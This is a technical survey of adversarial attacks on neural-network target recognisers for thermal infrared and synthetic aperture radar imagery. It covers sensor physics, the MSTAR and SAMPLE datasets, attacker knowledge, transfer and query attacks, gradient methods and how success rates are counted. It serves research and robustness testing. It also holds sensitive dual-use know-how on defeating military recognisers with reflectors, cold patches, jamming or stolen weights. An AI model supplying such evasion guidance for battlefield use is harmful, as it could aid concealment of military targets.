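# Adversarial examples against infrared and synthetic aperture radar target recognition

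## What thermal cameras and imaging radars record, and how recognisers read it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military term for software that finds or classifies objects, such as vehicles, people and ships, in sensor images. These recognisers often have to work where daylight cameras fail. A thermal infrared camera records heat radiation, so it works in complete darkness. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates the scene with its own microwaves and combines the echoes it receives along its flight path into one sharp image. It works by day or night and in any weather. Most current recognisers for both kinds of image are neural networks, models that learn from labelled examples which patterns belong to which object.

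An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that can make a neural network give a wrong answer, even when a person would not notice the change. Researchers have studied this weakness since 2014. Work on radar recognisers followed in 2020, as Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) recount in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*. The first radar attacks changed only the image file. Later attacks on both radar and thermal recognisers act on the scene itself, with reflectors, jamming, or hot, cold and insulating patches. An attacker who cannot reach the computer can act only on the radiation that reaches the sensor, so the physics of the sensor limits what the attack can do.

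### Thermal images

Every surface emits heat radiation, and every surface that is not a perfect emitter also reflects some radiation from its surroundings. For an opaque surface the two add up to

W = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT_s⁴

Here W is the power leaving each square metre of the surface, T is the surface's temperature and T_s that of its surroundings (both in kelvin), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the surface emits compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. The surface also absorbs a fraction ε of the radiation that reaches it and reflects the rest, so the second term is multiplied by 1 − ε.

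Emissivity matters as much as temperature. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives emissivities of about 0.8 for the surface of a car and 0.1 for aluminium. Suppose both materials are at 310 K (37 °C) and the surroundings are at 280 K (7 °C). The car surface then emits and reflects a total of about 489 W/m², and the aluminium about 366 W/m². A thermal camera converts the radiation it receives into an apparent temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would send out the same amount. The apparent temperature is roughly 32 °C for the car surface and 10 °C for the aluminium.

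The formula counts radiation at all wavelengths, whereas a camera responds only to a band of them. Narayanan, Ramanagopal and Narasimhan (2025), in *Dual Band Thermal Videography*, add up the radiation over the camera's band and get the same weighted sum, with weights ε and 1 − ε. Close to everyday temperatures the camera's signal is also nearly linear in temperature, so the apparent temperature is approximately εT + (1 − ε)T_s. For the two materials above this gives 304 K and 283 K, within a degree of the exact result. In such conditions the emitted and reflected parts are of similar size and cannot be separated from a single reading, so a warm, shiny panel reflecting a cold sky can look exactly like a cool, dull one. Narayanan and colleagues needed two wavelength bands and the change over time in a video to separate the two parts.

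The air between the target and the lens absorbs part of the target's radiation and adds some of its own. If the air transmits a fraction τ of the radiation, the difference in apparent temperature between two surfaces is multiplied by about τ. At τ = 0.7, the 21-degree contrast in the example becomes about 15 degrees. Narayanan and colleagues could neglect this effect because their camera was close to its subjects, but anyone assessing a sensor at military ranges must account for it.

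Thermal cameras mostly use one of two bands. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center put the mid-wave band at about 3–5 µm and the long-wave band at about 7–14 µm. Mid-wave cameras typically have cooled detectors. Long-wave cameras mostly have uncooled ones, whose sensing elements take time to warm and cool, so moving objects leave a smear. By day, mid-wave images also contain a good deal of reflected sunlight, while long-wave images consist mostly of emitted radiation. A patch that works in one band may therefore fail in the other, so a test report should state the band. Only five of the nine public sets of thermal drone images that Lenhard and colleagues reviewed came with this information.

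In either band, a thermal camera records a single grey channel that depends on the temperature and emissivity of surfaces (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *AdvDyn*), whereas an ordinary camera records three colour channels. A printed pattern that fools a recogniser of colour photographs vanishes from the thermal image if all its inks have the same emissivity and temperature.

Thermal images are also coarse. Those in the drone datasets are usually 640 × 512 pixels. With a 20-degree field of view, 640 pixels cover about 350 metres at a range of one kilometre, so a five-metre vehicle is only nine pixels long and any pattern finer than a pixel is averaged out. Mukhina (2026), in *Four times pixels of anything before it*, reports that the Ukrainian company Oko Camera is developing a thermal camera with four times as many pixels. With the same lens, a vehicle would cover the same number of pixels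 at twice the distance.

The last complication is automatic gain. The sensor records 12 to 16 bits per pixel, and the camera maps these values to the 256 grey levels of an 8-bit image, usually with a new mapping for every frame. In the simplest version, the coldest point in the frame becomes black and the hottest white. In a scene that spans 10 to 30 °C, a surface at 20 °C comes out mid-grey, at level 128. If an exhaust at 90 °C then enters the frame, the same surface drops to level 32, though its temperature hasn't changed. Many cameras also sharpen edges or raise contrast locally, and Lenhard and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the original signal from the recording without the settings.

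A simulated attack that pastes a black patch into a stored 8-bit image changes only the pixels the patch covers, but a real patch that is colder than anything else in view can shift the grey level of the whole frame, including the target.

### Radar images

A SAR stores radar echoes, and a processor calculates the image from them, with no lens to form it. Sandia National Laboratories (2021), a US government research centre, classes this as a computed imaging technique. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) sets out the whole chain for a simulated radar modelled on the one behind MSTAR, the public image set used in most studies of SAR recognition.

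The radar transmits a chirp, a pulse whose frequency rises steadily:

s(t) = A cos(2πf₀t + πKt²)

The centre frequency f₀ is 9.6 GHz, in the microwave X-band, and K is the rate at which the frequency rises. The frequency sweeps through a bandwidth B of 591 MHz over a pulse of 5 microseconds, a length the researchers estimated from comparable radars.

An object at distance r returns the chirp after a delay of 2r/c, where c is the speed of light. At 4,500 metres the delay is 30 microseconds. The pulse itself is so long that echoes from objects up to 750 metres apart in range overlap, and the raw recording looks like noise. The processor separates them by comparing the recording with a copy of the transmitted chirp at every possible delay. Each echo collapses into a narrow peak of width 1/B in time, which corresponds to a range resolution of

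c/2B = (3 × 10⁸ m/s) / (2 × 591 × 10⁶ Hz) ≈ 0.25 m

Working radars do somewhat worse than this ideal figure, because the peak has weak ripples on either side and the filters that suppress them also widen the peak. Freeman (1995) quotes 0.5 metres for a bandwidth of 500 MHz, where the formula gives 0.3 metres. Recognition depends on the resolution being much finer than the target, which lets the radar distinguish individual scattering centres (points on the object that return a strong echo). A coarser radar would register the whole object as one blob.

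The radar uses the aircraft's movement to resolve detail across the line of sight. Between one pulse and the next, the distance to each point on the ground changes by a small fraction of the wavelength, which is about 3 centimetres. This shifts the phase of the echo (its position within the wave cycle), and points at different positions along the track produce different sequences of phases. The processor uses these sequences to sort the echoes a second time, by position along the track. If the radar views the target over an angle Δθ (in radians), the cross-range resolution is λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the wavelength. To reach 0.3 metres, the aircraft has to cover an arc of 3 degrees. At 4,500 metres, with the speed of 50 m/s and the 1,200 pulses per second that Lemeire and colleagues assume, that arc is 230 metres long and takes nearly 5 seconds and some 5,600 pulses.

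The result is a complex image, in which each pixel holds a magnitude and a phase. Recognisers usually take only the magnitude. The processing before that step is linear, so the complex image of two objects is the sum of their separate images, as long as no wave bounces from one to the other. Magnitudes do not simply add, because two equally strong echoes in one pixel may double the amplitude or cancel each other, and a shift of a quarter of the wavelength, less than a centimetre, switches between the two. Simulating an attack by adding bright spots to a magnitude image ignores this interference.

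The same interference produces speckle, the grainy texture of every SAR image. A pixel of grass contains many stalks and clods at slightly different distances from the radar. Their echoes add with essentially random phases, so neighbouring pixels of a uniform meadow range from nearly black to bright. A second pass along exactly the same track would reproduce the speckle if nothing on the ground had moved, even though it looks like noise.

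A target also casts a shadow, because it blocks the beam and the ground behind it returns no echo, so that ground appears dark. When the radar looks from 75 degrees off the vertical, a typical angle in MSTAR, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow over 9 metres long. The shadow's outline carries information about the vehicle's shape. The side of the vehicle facing the radar appears bright, while the far side may return almost nothing. This also constrains an attacker, because a reflector in the shadow receives no beam to reflect.

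The aspect angle, the direction from which the sensor views the target, matters most for everything that follows. A car door reflects microwaves like a mirror, so it sends a strong echo back only when the radar faces it almost squarely. Dungan, Ash and colleagues (2012), in *Wide Angle SAR Data for Target Discrimination Research*, released data from an aircraft that circled a scene 31 times with an X-band radar and imaged 33 civilian vehicles from all sides. As the radar circled one car, the echo peaked at the rear, the front and the two sides. Images from 5-degree slices of the orbit look like four different objects, and only the sum over the full circle resembles a car from above. Small changes to the vehicle also matter, so the experimenters opened the boot of one car, a door of another and the windows of a third. Because the image changes so much with angle, a recogniser has to learn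 each vehicle from many directions, and an attacker who does not know where the radar will fly has to fool it from many directions too.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes a cropped image of one object and scores each class it was trained on, for example ten types of military vehicle. It outputs the class with the highest score. Unless its designers have added a way to reject images, it will label a tractor as one of those ten types.

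A detector takes a whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a confidence that it contains an object, and scores for the possible classes. The software reports only boxes above a confidence threshold, and the choice of threshold can greatly change a trial's outcome. Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the true positions. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, count a car as found if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half the area they cover together.

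Reported accuracy is much higher for classification than for detection. Lemeire and colleagues trained five classifiers on MSTAR and measured accuracies between 98.8% and 99.7%. Lenhard and colleagues trained YOLO detectors on long-wave infrared images of drones, and their best configuration missed more than 40% of them. It did worst on very small targets, against cluttered urban backgrounds, and during thermal crossover, when target and background have the same apparent temperature. The composition of the training data mattered more than the size or generation of the model. Vehicles are easier to detect than distant drones, so the 40% figure does not apply to tanks. Even so, thermal detectors often fail without any attacker, so a missed target can be attributed to an adversarial patch only after the same target has been tested without it.

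### Adversarial examples and success rates

Peng and colleagues give the standard definition. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the image such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while D(x + δ, x) ≤ b

where D measures how far apart two images are and b is a budget that keeps the change small. In the most common version D is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that raises the classifier's error the most, usually by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move. A budget on pixels makes sense for a tampered file. For a change to a real object the sensible limit is what metal, foil or heat can do, and such a change may be large and plainly visible.

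The success rate, which some papers call the fooling rate, measures how often an attack works. Lemeire and colleagues define it as

success rate = (cases correct without the attack and wrong with it) / (cases correct without the attack)

Suppose a classifier gets 980 of 1,000 images right, and an attack turns 490 of those into errors. The attack's success rate is 50%, since the rate leaves out the 20 images the classifier already got wrong.

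Not every paper follows this rule. Zhu and colleagues, who put aluminium stickers on cars, define success as the share of all cars that the detector misses, including those it would have missed without stickers. They also publish the miss rates for cars without stickers. In their simulated images, Faster R-CNN, the detector for which they designed the stickers, missed only 2.1% of these cars. YOLOv3, which they did not use in the design, missed 25.2% of cars without stickers and 86.5% with them. If the cars it had missed before stayed missed, the stickers hid 82% of the cars it could otherwise find. That is still a strong effect, but with a weak detector and a mild attack, much of the reported success could consist of cars the detector would have missed anyway.

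### MSTAR and SAMPLE

The MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset comes from radar flights over parked vehicles, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned in the 1990s. The version that most studies use has ten classes: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four armoured personnel carriers and scout cars (BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2), the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The radar sent and received horizontally polarised waves, and Lemeire and colleagues list a pixel spacing of 0.3 metres. Each image shows one vehicle, roughly in the centre.

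The set's strength is its coverage of aspect angles. It has 2,425 images taken at 75 degrees from the vertical, with 195 to 274 for each class, spread around the full circle. It has another 2,747 taken at 73 degrees. Only three classes also have images from steeper viewpoints, at 60 and 45 degrees.

The MSTAR dataset lacks variety. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all the images of a class show the same physical scene from different directions. With 274 images in a circle, neighbours are only 1.3 degrees apart, so if a researcher splits the images at random, almost every test image has a nearly identical one in the training set. An accuracy of 99% is then weak evidence that the classifier would recognise another T-72 on different ground, especially since *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* notes that some methods classify MSTAR images well even with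 the target hidden. An attack that fools a classifier trained on such narrow data may work better or worse against a fielded one.

Radar flights are expensive, which makes simulation attractive. The SAMPLE dataset pairs part of MSTAR with simulated images of the same vehicles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the team made these images. They corrected errors in computer models of the vehicles, then used photographs and reports from the original flights to set every door, hatch and piece of equipment to its position on the day of the flight. The radar's wavelength was 3 centimetres, so details of that size affect the echo. The team also copied the radar's settings, pixel spacing and image formation method.

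The simulated images in SAMPLE still differ from the measured ones. The simulated ground is flat and empty, while the real ground had slopes, rocks and plants. The simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt, and the calculation uses approximations because solving the wave equations exactly would take too long. The simulated vehicles look much like the real ones to the eye, but the differences affect recognition. A network trained on measured images recognised other measured images almost perfectly, but accuracy fell dramatically when the network was trained only on synthetic images. Most physical attacks on SAR recognisers have only been simulated, and SAMPLE gives a rough idea of how inaccurate even a careful simulation can be.

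The US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) distributes a large database for thermal recognisers. It contains mid-wave infrared and visible images of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles at many ranges and aspect angles, with calculated temperature differences between target and background. Published attacks tend to use more ordinary images. Zhu et al. and Chen et al. both used a set of street scenes that the camera maker FLIR released for self-driving car research.

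### Present military use

Armed forces use automatic recognition in combat, and the best public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. In October 2026, Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, described how Ukrainian forces use it at the front. One user said the software finds a target a kilometre away, which the user may not even see, and marks it with a small square. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) reports that Ukraine analyses drone video with AI and detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. The outlet belongs to a Ukrainian government initiative, so the speed is best read as an official claim.

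A study of autonomous long-range weapons by the Ukrainian open-source investigation group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology outlet AIN (2026) reports that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. Its evidence for Russian weapons that search for and choose their own targets is less certain, because it comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

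These reports support the claim that recognisers are used on drone imagery. They do not establish that the imagery is thermal, since many drones carry daylight cameras. An attack with cold patches is relevant only where the recogniser uses images from a thermal camera.

The explicit link to thermal imagery comes from advertising. In October 2026 InternetUA reported that the US company Teledyne FLIR had presented Prism A-ISR, software for reconnaissance drones that detects, classifies and tracks up to 16 objects on the ground and works with mid-wave and long-wave thermal cameras. According to the manufacturer, it removes noise and haze, steadies the picture and raises its resolution before it looks for targets, all in about 10 milliseconds. The launch does not show that the software has been fielded, but the description is useful to testers because a patch would have to survive this heavy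 processing. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two firms will expand production of autonomy systems for drones and expect to release their first thermal cameras in 2027.

For radar, the firm evidence concerns sensors. Lemeire and colleagues count 48 SAR satellites operated by ICEYE and 7 by Capella Space in June 2025. So many satellites produce more images than analysts can comfortably read, and SAR images are hard for people to interpret, so armed forces have an obvious reason to automate the work. Peng and colleagues name military and maritime surveillance among the applications of SAR recognition, but only in general terms. This evidence does not confirm that any particular force relies on a neural network to pick targets out of radar images.

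## Stating the attack: what is changed, to what end, and what the attacker knows

Armed forces publish little about the recognisers they use, so researchers compute and test attacks on models they have trained themselves. A success rate alone leaves out most of what determines whether such an attack would work in the field. For example, *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 78.6% against eight classifiers trained on MSTAR. The software slightly warps the finished radar image, computing the warp for each classifier with full access to its weights. The reported rate means that an attacker who has the weights and can alter the image files can make a classifier misidentify, on average, about four in five of the images it would otherwise get right. This is little evidence of whether the attack would work on a real vehicle in the field. The researchers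 call a physical version challenging and mention deceptive jamming, which feeds a radar false echoes, as a possible route.

A claim about an attack can be tested once it specifies the recogniser, what the attacker changes, what error the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, the observation conditions and how successes are counted.

### Entry points

To change a stored image, the attacker needs write access somewhere between the processor that forms the image and the recogniser, for example on a ground station's disk. The attacker can then set every pixel exactly, but could often delete the image or edit the recogniser's output instead. Attacks on image files are therefore mainly useful for measuring how fragile a model is in the laboratory.

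An attacker can change the radar echo before the image is formed, either by transmitting altered copies of the radar's pulses or by covering an object with a surface whose reflection can be switched electronically. This requires no access to the opponent's computers, but the equipment must be in the beam and closely match the radar's signal. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false echo by 1.5 metres in range, or five pixels at a spacing of 0.3 metres. Peng and colleagues suggest that switchable surfaces could reproduce their changes to image files in a real echo, but they did not test this. Echo attacks do not work on thermal cameras, which transmit no signal.

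An attacker who changes the physical scene needs access to the target or the ground around it, which a force hiding its own vehicles already has. The attacker also loses control over individual pixels. For radar, Lemeire and colleagues found no validated flight test of such an attack in the literature.

### Aims

An attacker may want the recogniser to miss a target, assign it the wrong class, or report a target that isn't there, and each aim needs its own test.

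An attack meant to hide a vehicle has to fool a detector. A classifier only names the vehicle in an image already cropped around it, so a high success rate against a classifier can't show that the vehicle would escape detection.

If an attack is meant to change the predicted class, its description should specify whether any wrong class counts as success. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, show an altered image of a 2S1 howitzer that two networks classify as a T-62 tank. This is a success if any wrong class counts, but a howitzer is no safer for being mistaken for a tank. Making the howitzer pass for a truck is harder because only one of the nine wrong classes will do. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*, describe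 their work as the first in which an attack aimed at a chosen class transfers to SAR models whose weights the attacker lacks.

An attack claimed to create false targets needs to be tested on scenes that contain no target. The success rate is then the share of these scenes in which the detector reports nothing before the attack and a target after it.

### What the attacker knows

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers whose weights the attacker does not have. It sorts them by whether the attacker can submit images to the model and see its answers, how much each answer reveals, how much data the attacker holds, and how closely that data resembles the model's training data. The survey found that some papers claimed to beat earlier methods only because they had given their own attacker more knowledge.

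The model's weights are the most useful single item for an attacker, because with them the attacker can calculate the gradient and test the attack any number of times without the opponent noticing. The calculation is the same whether the attacker stole the weights, took them from a crashed drone or downloaded them. The training data is less useful, but the attacker can use it to train a similar model.

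An attack on a sensor also depends on what the attacker knows about the sensor's specifications and the time and angle of observation. The attacker cannot read these from the model's weights, which turn an array of pixels into scores, because the radar's frequency and the camera's gain act before that array exists. The size of the array and the list of classes offer hints, but many sensors could produce an array of the same size. An attacker who steals the whole software package may also find the code that scales the images, but the package will not contain the route of a flight that has not yet been planned.

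The attacker has to get this information elsewhere. Peng and colleagues point to intelligence reports and to the radar's own signals, which reveal its frequency and the direction it transmits from. An attacker can predict when a satellite will pass and from which side it can look, because its orbit is predictable. With an aircraft, the attacker can learn the direction only once the radar is transmitting, which may be too late to rearrange anything on the ground.

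Lemeire and colleagues simulated an attacker who has the weights and the radar's specifications and places a single reflector. The success rate reached 99.2% when the attacker knew the exact angle, but averaged 47.3% when the true angle could lie up to 45 degrees to either side of the estimate. The 99.2% figure is a best case, because the researchers tested each reflector position on the same image they had used to choose it.

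### How transfer attacks work

An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate, compute the attack on it and hope that the result also fools the real model, which the literature calls the victim. Let L be the victim's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. For a small change δ to an image x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ‖∇L(x)‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

where ∇L(x) is the victim's gradient, the bars denote length, and θ is the angle between the gradient and the change. An attacker with the weights can make δ follow the gradient, so that cos θ = 1. Otherwise δ follows the surrogate's gradient. If cos θ is then 0.1, the same amount of change raises the victim's loss by only a tenth as much. If it is negative, the change makes the victim's answer better.

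Even a small positive cosine is useful, though. A 64 × 64 pixel image has 4,096 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, as often negative as positive. This is why random noise rarely fools a classifier. The gradients of two networks trained to recognise the same vehicles usually align a little better than chance, and an attack that takes many steps can exploit this.

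Peng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences between the models and between the data. Either difference can make a transfer attack fail, and an attacker who can't query the victim model won't find out whether the attack works until it is under way.

### From simulated to measured radar images

Most transfer tests on SAR classifiers train the surrogate and the victim on the same images. Peng and colleagues object that a real attacker would not have the victim's data. They tested how well an attack would work if the attacker instead used simulated radar images of its own vehicles, which an army can produce.

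They used 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images of ten vehicles from the SAMPLE dataset. They trained eleven victim models on the measured images and three surrogate models on the simulated ones. For each pair, they computed a perturbation on the simulated image and added it to the measured one, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 grey levels. They then counted every perturbed image that the victim misclassified. The resulting rate is almost the same as the success rate defined earlier, because each victim classified at least 99.78% of the measured images correctly before the attack.

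A standard gradient attack succeeded on 99.6% of the images when the attacker had the weights of the victim, a ResNet-18 network. The same perturbations fooled the other ten victims, trained on the same measured images, 51.9% of the time on average. When the attacker instead computed the perturbations on a surrogate ResNet-18 trained only on simulated images, they fooled the eleven victims 25.0% of the time on average. Random noise of the same strength caused errors in less than 0.2% of cases.

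The researchers then improved the surrogate without using any measured data, with a method they call the transferability estimation attack (TEA). It rests on a guess that a simulated image with added noise can stand in for a measured one. They retrain the surrogate so that its gradients on the clean and the noisy image point in similar directions. Then they adjust two settings of the network's architecture to increase this agreement, while keeping the gradients close to those of the network before the adjustment. The average success rates for the three surrogates were:

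| Surrogate | Trained on measured images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated images with TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

TEA thus recovered most of what the attacker had lost by not having measured images. Results for individual victim networks varied widely around the averages. The improved ResNet-18 surrogate fooled one network 29% of the time and another 68%, so testing against only one could have made the attack look either weak or strong. Success also depended on the attack algorithm. An algorithm that smooths the gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on exact position, reached 78.7% with measured images, 42.5% with simulated ones and 56.2% with TEA.

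Someone who builds a surrogate to test their own system may underestimate the threat if they pick the most accurate one. Adding noise to the training images raised the surrogate's accuracy on measured images from 66% to 91% but lowered its attack success rate from 25.0% to 17.6%. In repeated runs of the full TEA method, accuracy fell to 47% while the success rate rose to 45%.

The design also gives the attacker advantages that a battlefield would not. The two images in a pair share a viewing direction, so the attacker in effect knows the angle, and the perturbation lands on the right pixels. The victim models had trained on every measured image used in the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to attacks on new images. The attack succeeded less often when surrogates and victims trained on different random samples of 70% of the data. TEA also helped less when the attacker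 was limited to adding three artificial scattering centres, which is closer to what reflectors can do. On 100 images and four victims, this attack succeeded 26% of the time without TEA and 35% with it. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) adds another round of retraining to the surrogate and reports stronger transfer than earlier methods.

On this evidence, having the weights roughly doubles the success rate of a well-prepared attack on the image file, from 47% to nearly 100%. Lemeire and colleagues found that success fell by about as much when their attacker had the weights but knew the angle only to within 45 degrees. The two experiments are too different to compare closely, but they suggest that stealing the weights is not enough to make an attack on the scene reliable.

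### Where transfer breaks down

Kim and colleagues compared attacks that change different parts of a radar image. They computed perturbations on one network, VGG16, and tried them on seven others, all trained on MSTAR. Changes to the background transferred 33.3% of the time on average, changes to the shadow 8.6% and changes to the vehicle itself 4.9%. They attribute the vehicle's low rate to overfitting, because the vehicle holds the most information and a perturbation there exploits details of how VGG16 in particular processes it.

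The size of the background may also contribute. At a pixel spacing of 0.3 metres, a vehicle of 7 by 3.5 metres covers about 270 pixels, less than 2% of a 128 × 128 image. With the same limit on each pixel, a change to the background is therefore far larger in total. Whatever the cause, the result is unfavourable for an attacker who can alter only the vehicle. The rates are also calculated more favourably to the attacker than those of Peng and colleagues, because Kim and colleagues tested only images that had already fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate half the time and a third of those images transfer, it fools the victim in about one case in six, assuming that images which failed on the surrogate also fail on the victim.

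How well an attack transfers also depends on the type of network. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels through small filters, whereas transformers can relate distant parts of the image directly. *MAS-PD* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on transformers fooled convolutional SAR classifiers 67% of the time, compared with less than 40% for other methods. Transfer also varies in simulated physical attacks, but reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues optimised on one convolutional network fooled another 76.9% of the time.

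Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, found a similar divide among thermal detectors. They designed a cold patch using YOLOv3, a convolutional detector, and pasted it into thermal images of pedestrians. The patch transferred to eight other detectors at rates from 63.3% for YOLOF, also convolutional, down to 14.3% for the transformer DETR. Patches designed using DETR seemed to transfer much better, at up to 92%, but the percentages in that part of the results could have come from 20 images or fewer, so they are weak evidence.

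### Attacks through queries

An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the recogniser by submitting an image, noting the output, altering the image and trying again. Suya and colleagues divide query methods into those that use the outputs to estimate the gradient and those that search without one. Confidence scores help the attacker more than labels alone, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 shows that a change is working even when the label stays the same.

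Wu and Xu, of China's National University of Defense Technology, describe a query-based attack on SAR classifiers that uses the output probabilities and changes only a small part of the image. Hu and colleagues also designed their thermal patch through queries. They started with 50 candidate patches and revised all of them ten times, testing every version on the whole set of images. That takes 550 passes through the set, or 55,000 queries for only 100 images with one simulated distortion of each. The resulting patch hid 62.4% of the people whom YOLOv3 had found.

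An attacker could not send 55,000 queries to an enemy drone in flight, because only the enemy sees its outputs. An attack like this is realistic if the attacker has a copy of the recogniser or uses a surrogate, which would make it a transfer attack. Hu and colleagues also wore real patches in front of a camera, but they scored that trial with YOLOv3, the detector they had queried, so it does not show that a real patch transfers to another detector.

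Capturing a drone gives an attacker more access to its target recognition model. Suya and colleagues note that someone who has a model on their own hardware can query it without limit, even if encryption protects the weights. The attacker can also use the outputs to train a better surrogate, so encrypting the weights slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

### Two claims written out

The table fills in the statement for two invented claims. The radar column gives the attacker the same knowledge that Lemeire and colleagues assumed.

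| | Airborne radar classifier | Thermal detector on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Ten vehicle classes; cropped X-band images with 0.3 m pixels | Finds vehicles in long-wave video of 640 × 512 pixels; threshold 0.5 |
| Change | Reflectors on and near a parked vehicle | Cold patches on a parked vehicle |
| Aim | Any wrong class | No report of the vehicle |
| Attacker knows | Weights; radar specifications | Scores from a different detector; camera's band |
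| Attacker does not know | Time and direction of the flight | Weights, threshold and gain; time, height and direction of the flight |
| Trial | 36 directions, 10 degrees apart, with and without reflectors | Several ranges, by day and by night, with and without patches |
| Success | Right class without reflectors, wrong class with them, from the same direction | No report during a whole pass, where the detector found the bare vehicle on a matching pass |

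Suppose that without reflectors the radar classifier identifies the target correctly from 35 of 36 directions, and that adding reflectors causes errors in 21 of those 35. The success rate of the attack is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 74%. Images from neighbouring directions resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. These results would rule out a 90% success rate but could not distinguish 50% from 70%.

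A patch that succeeds against a thermal detector when results are counted by frame can fail when they are counted by pass. A ten-second pass at 30 frames a second produces 300 frames. If the detector misses the vehicle in 95% of them, it still reports the vehicle 15 times, and an operator needs only one good report.

The claim should also state the range. Hu and colleagues used only images in which the person was more than 120 pixels tall. With a 640-pixel camera and a 20-degree field of view, a 1.8-metre person appears that tall only within about 27 metres, much closer than a reconnaissance drone would normally fly.

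Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the detection threshold. Hu and colleagues counted a person as hidden once the score fell below 0.5, so a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 was a success. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.3 would still see that person marked on the screen. If testers publish the scores with and without the patch, readers can apply their own system's threshold.

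## Attacks on the radar image file

An attacker who can overwrite the image file can give every pixel any value, so the only limit is one the researcher sets. Most published attacks on SAR recognisers are of this kind, according to Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*. The attacks' success rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, and much of that variation depends on which pixels the attack may change and by how much.

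### Gradient steps

For a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and the loss L, the gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The simplest attack moves each pixel by the full amount allowed, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps its sign. With ε = 16 grey levels, pixels with gradients of 0.02 and 0.0001 both get 16 levels brighter, and a pixel with a gradient of −0.02 gets 16 levels darker. This is the best choice when the change to each pixel is limited to ε. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times change, and no pixel can add more to that sum than ε times the size of its gradient. Each pixel adds very little, but the contributions add up over the 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128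 image.

The method's usual name is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) calls it fast but relatively weak. The calculation treats the loss as a straight line, and once every pixel has moved by 16 levels the original gradient is out of date. The repeated form takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

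xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))}

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With ε = 16 and α = 2, a pixel needs at least eight steps to reach that limit. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), the field's standard attack for measuring robustness. *ARMOR* (2026), for example, defines the robustness of a SAR classifier as its accuracy under PGD at a stated limit.

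Zhang and colleagues attacked eight classifiers trained on MSTAR, with full access to the weights, and measured average success rates of 69.8% for the single-step attack and 73.0% for PGD. Peng and colleagues (2024) reached 99.6% with a similar attack on one network, using the SAMPLE dataset. The limit on how much each pixel can change may explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.24 dB for their single-step images, which corresponds to a typical change of 7 grey levels per pixel, while Peng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16.

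### One perturbation for many images

The gradient attack needs the exact image it is going to alter. A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image. To find it, the attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of N images,

(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

using the same repeated steps, but with a gradient averaged over the collection. The attacker can do this work before the target image exists.

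In *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) computed universal adversarial patterns without access to the attacked classifier's weights, architecture or training data. With pixel changes limited to 16 grey levels, one pattern fooled eight MSTAR classifiers 64.6% of the time on average.

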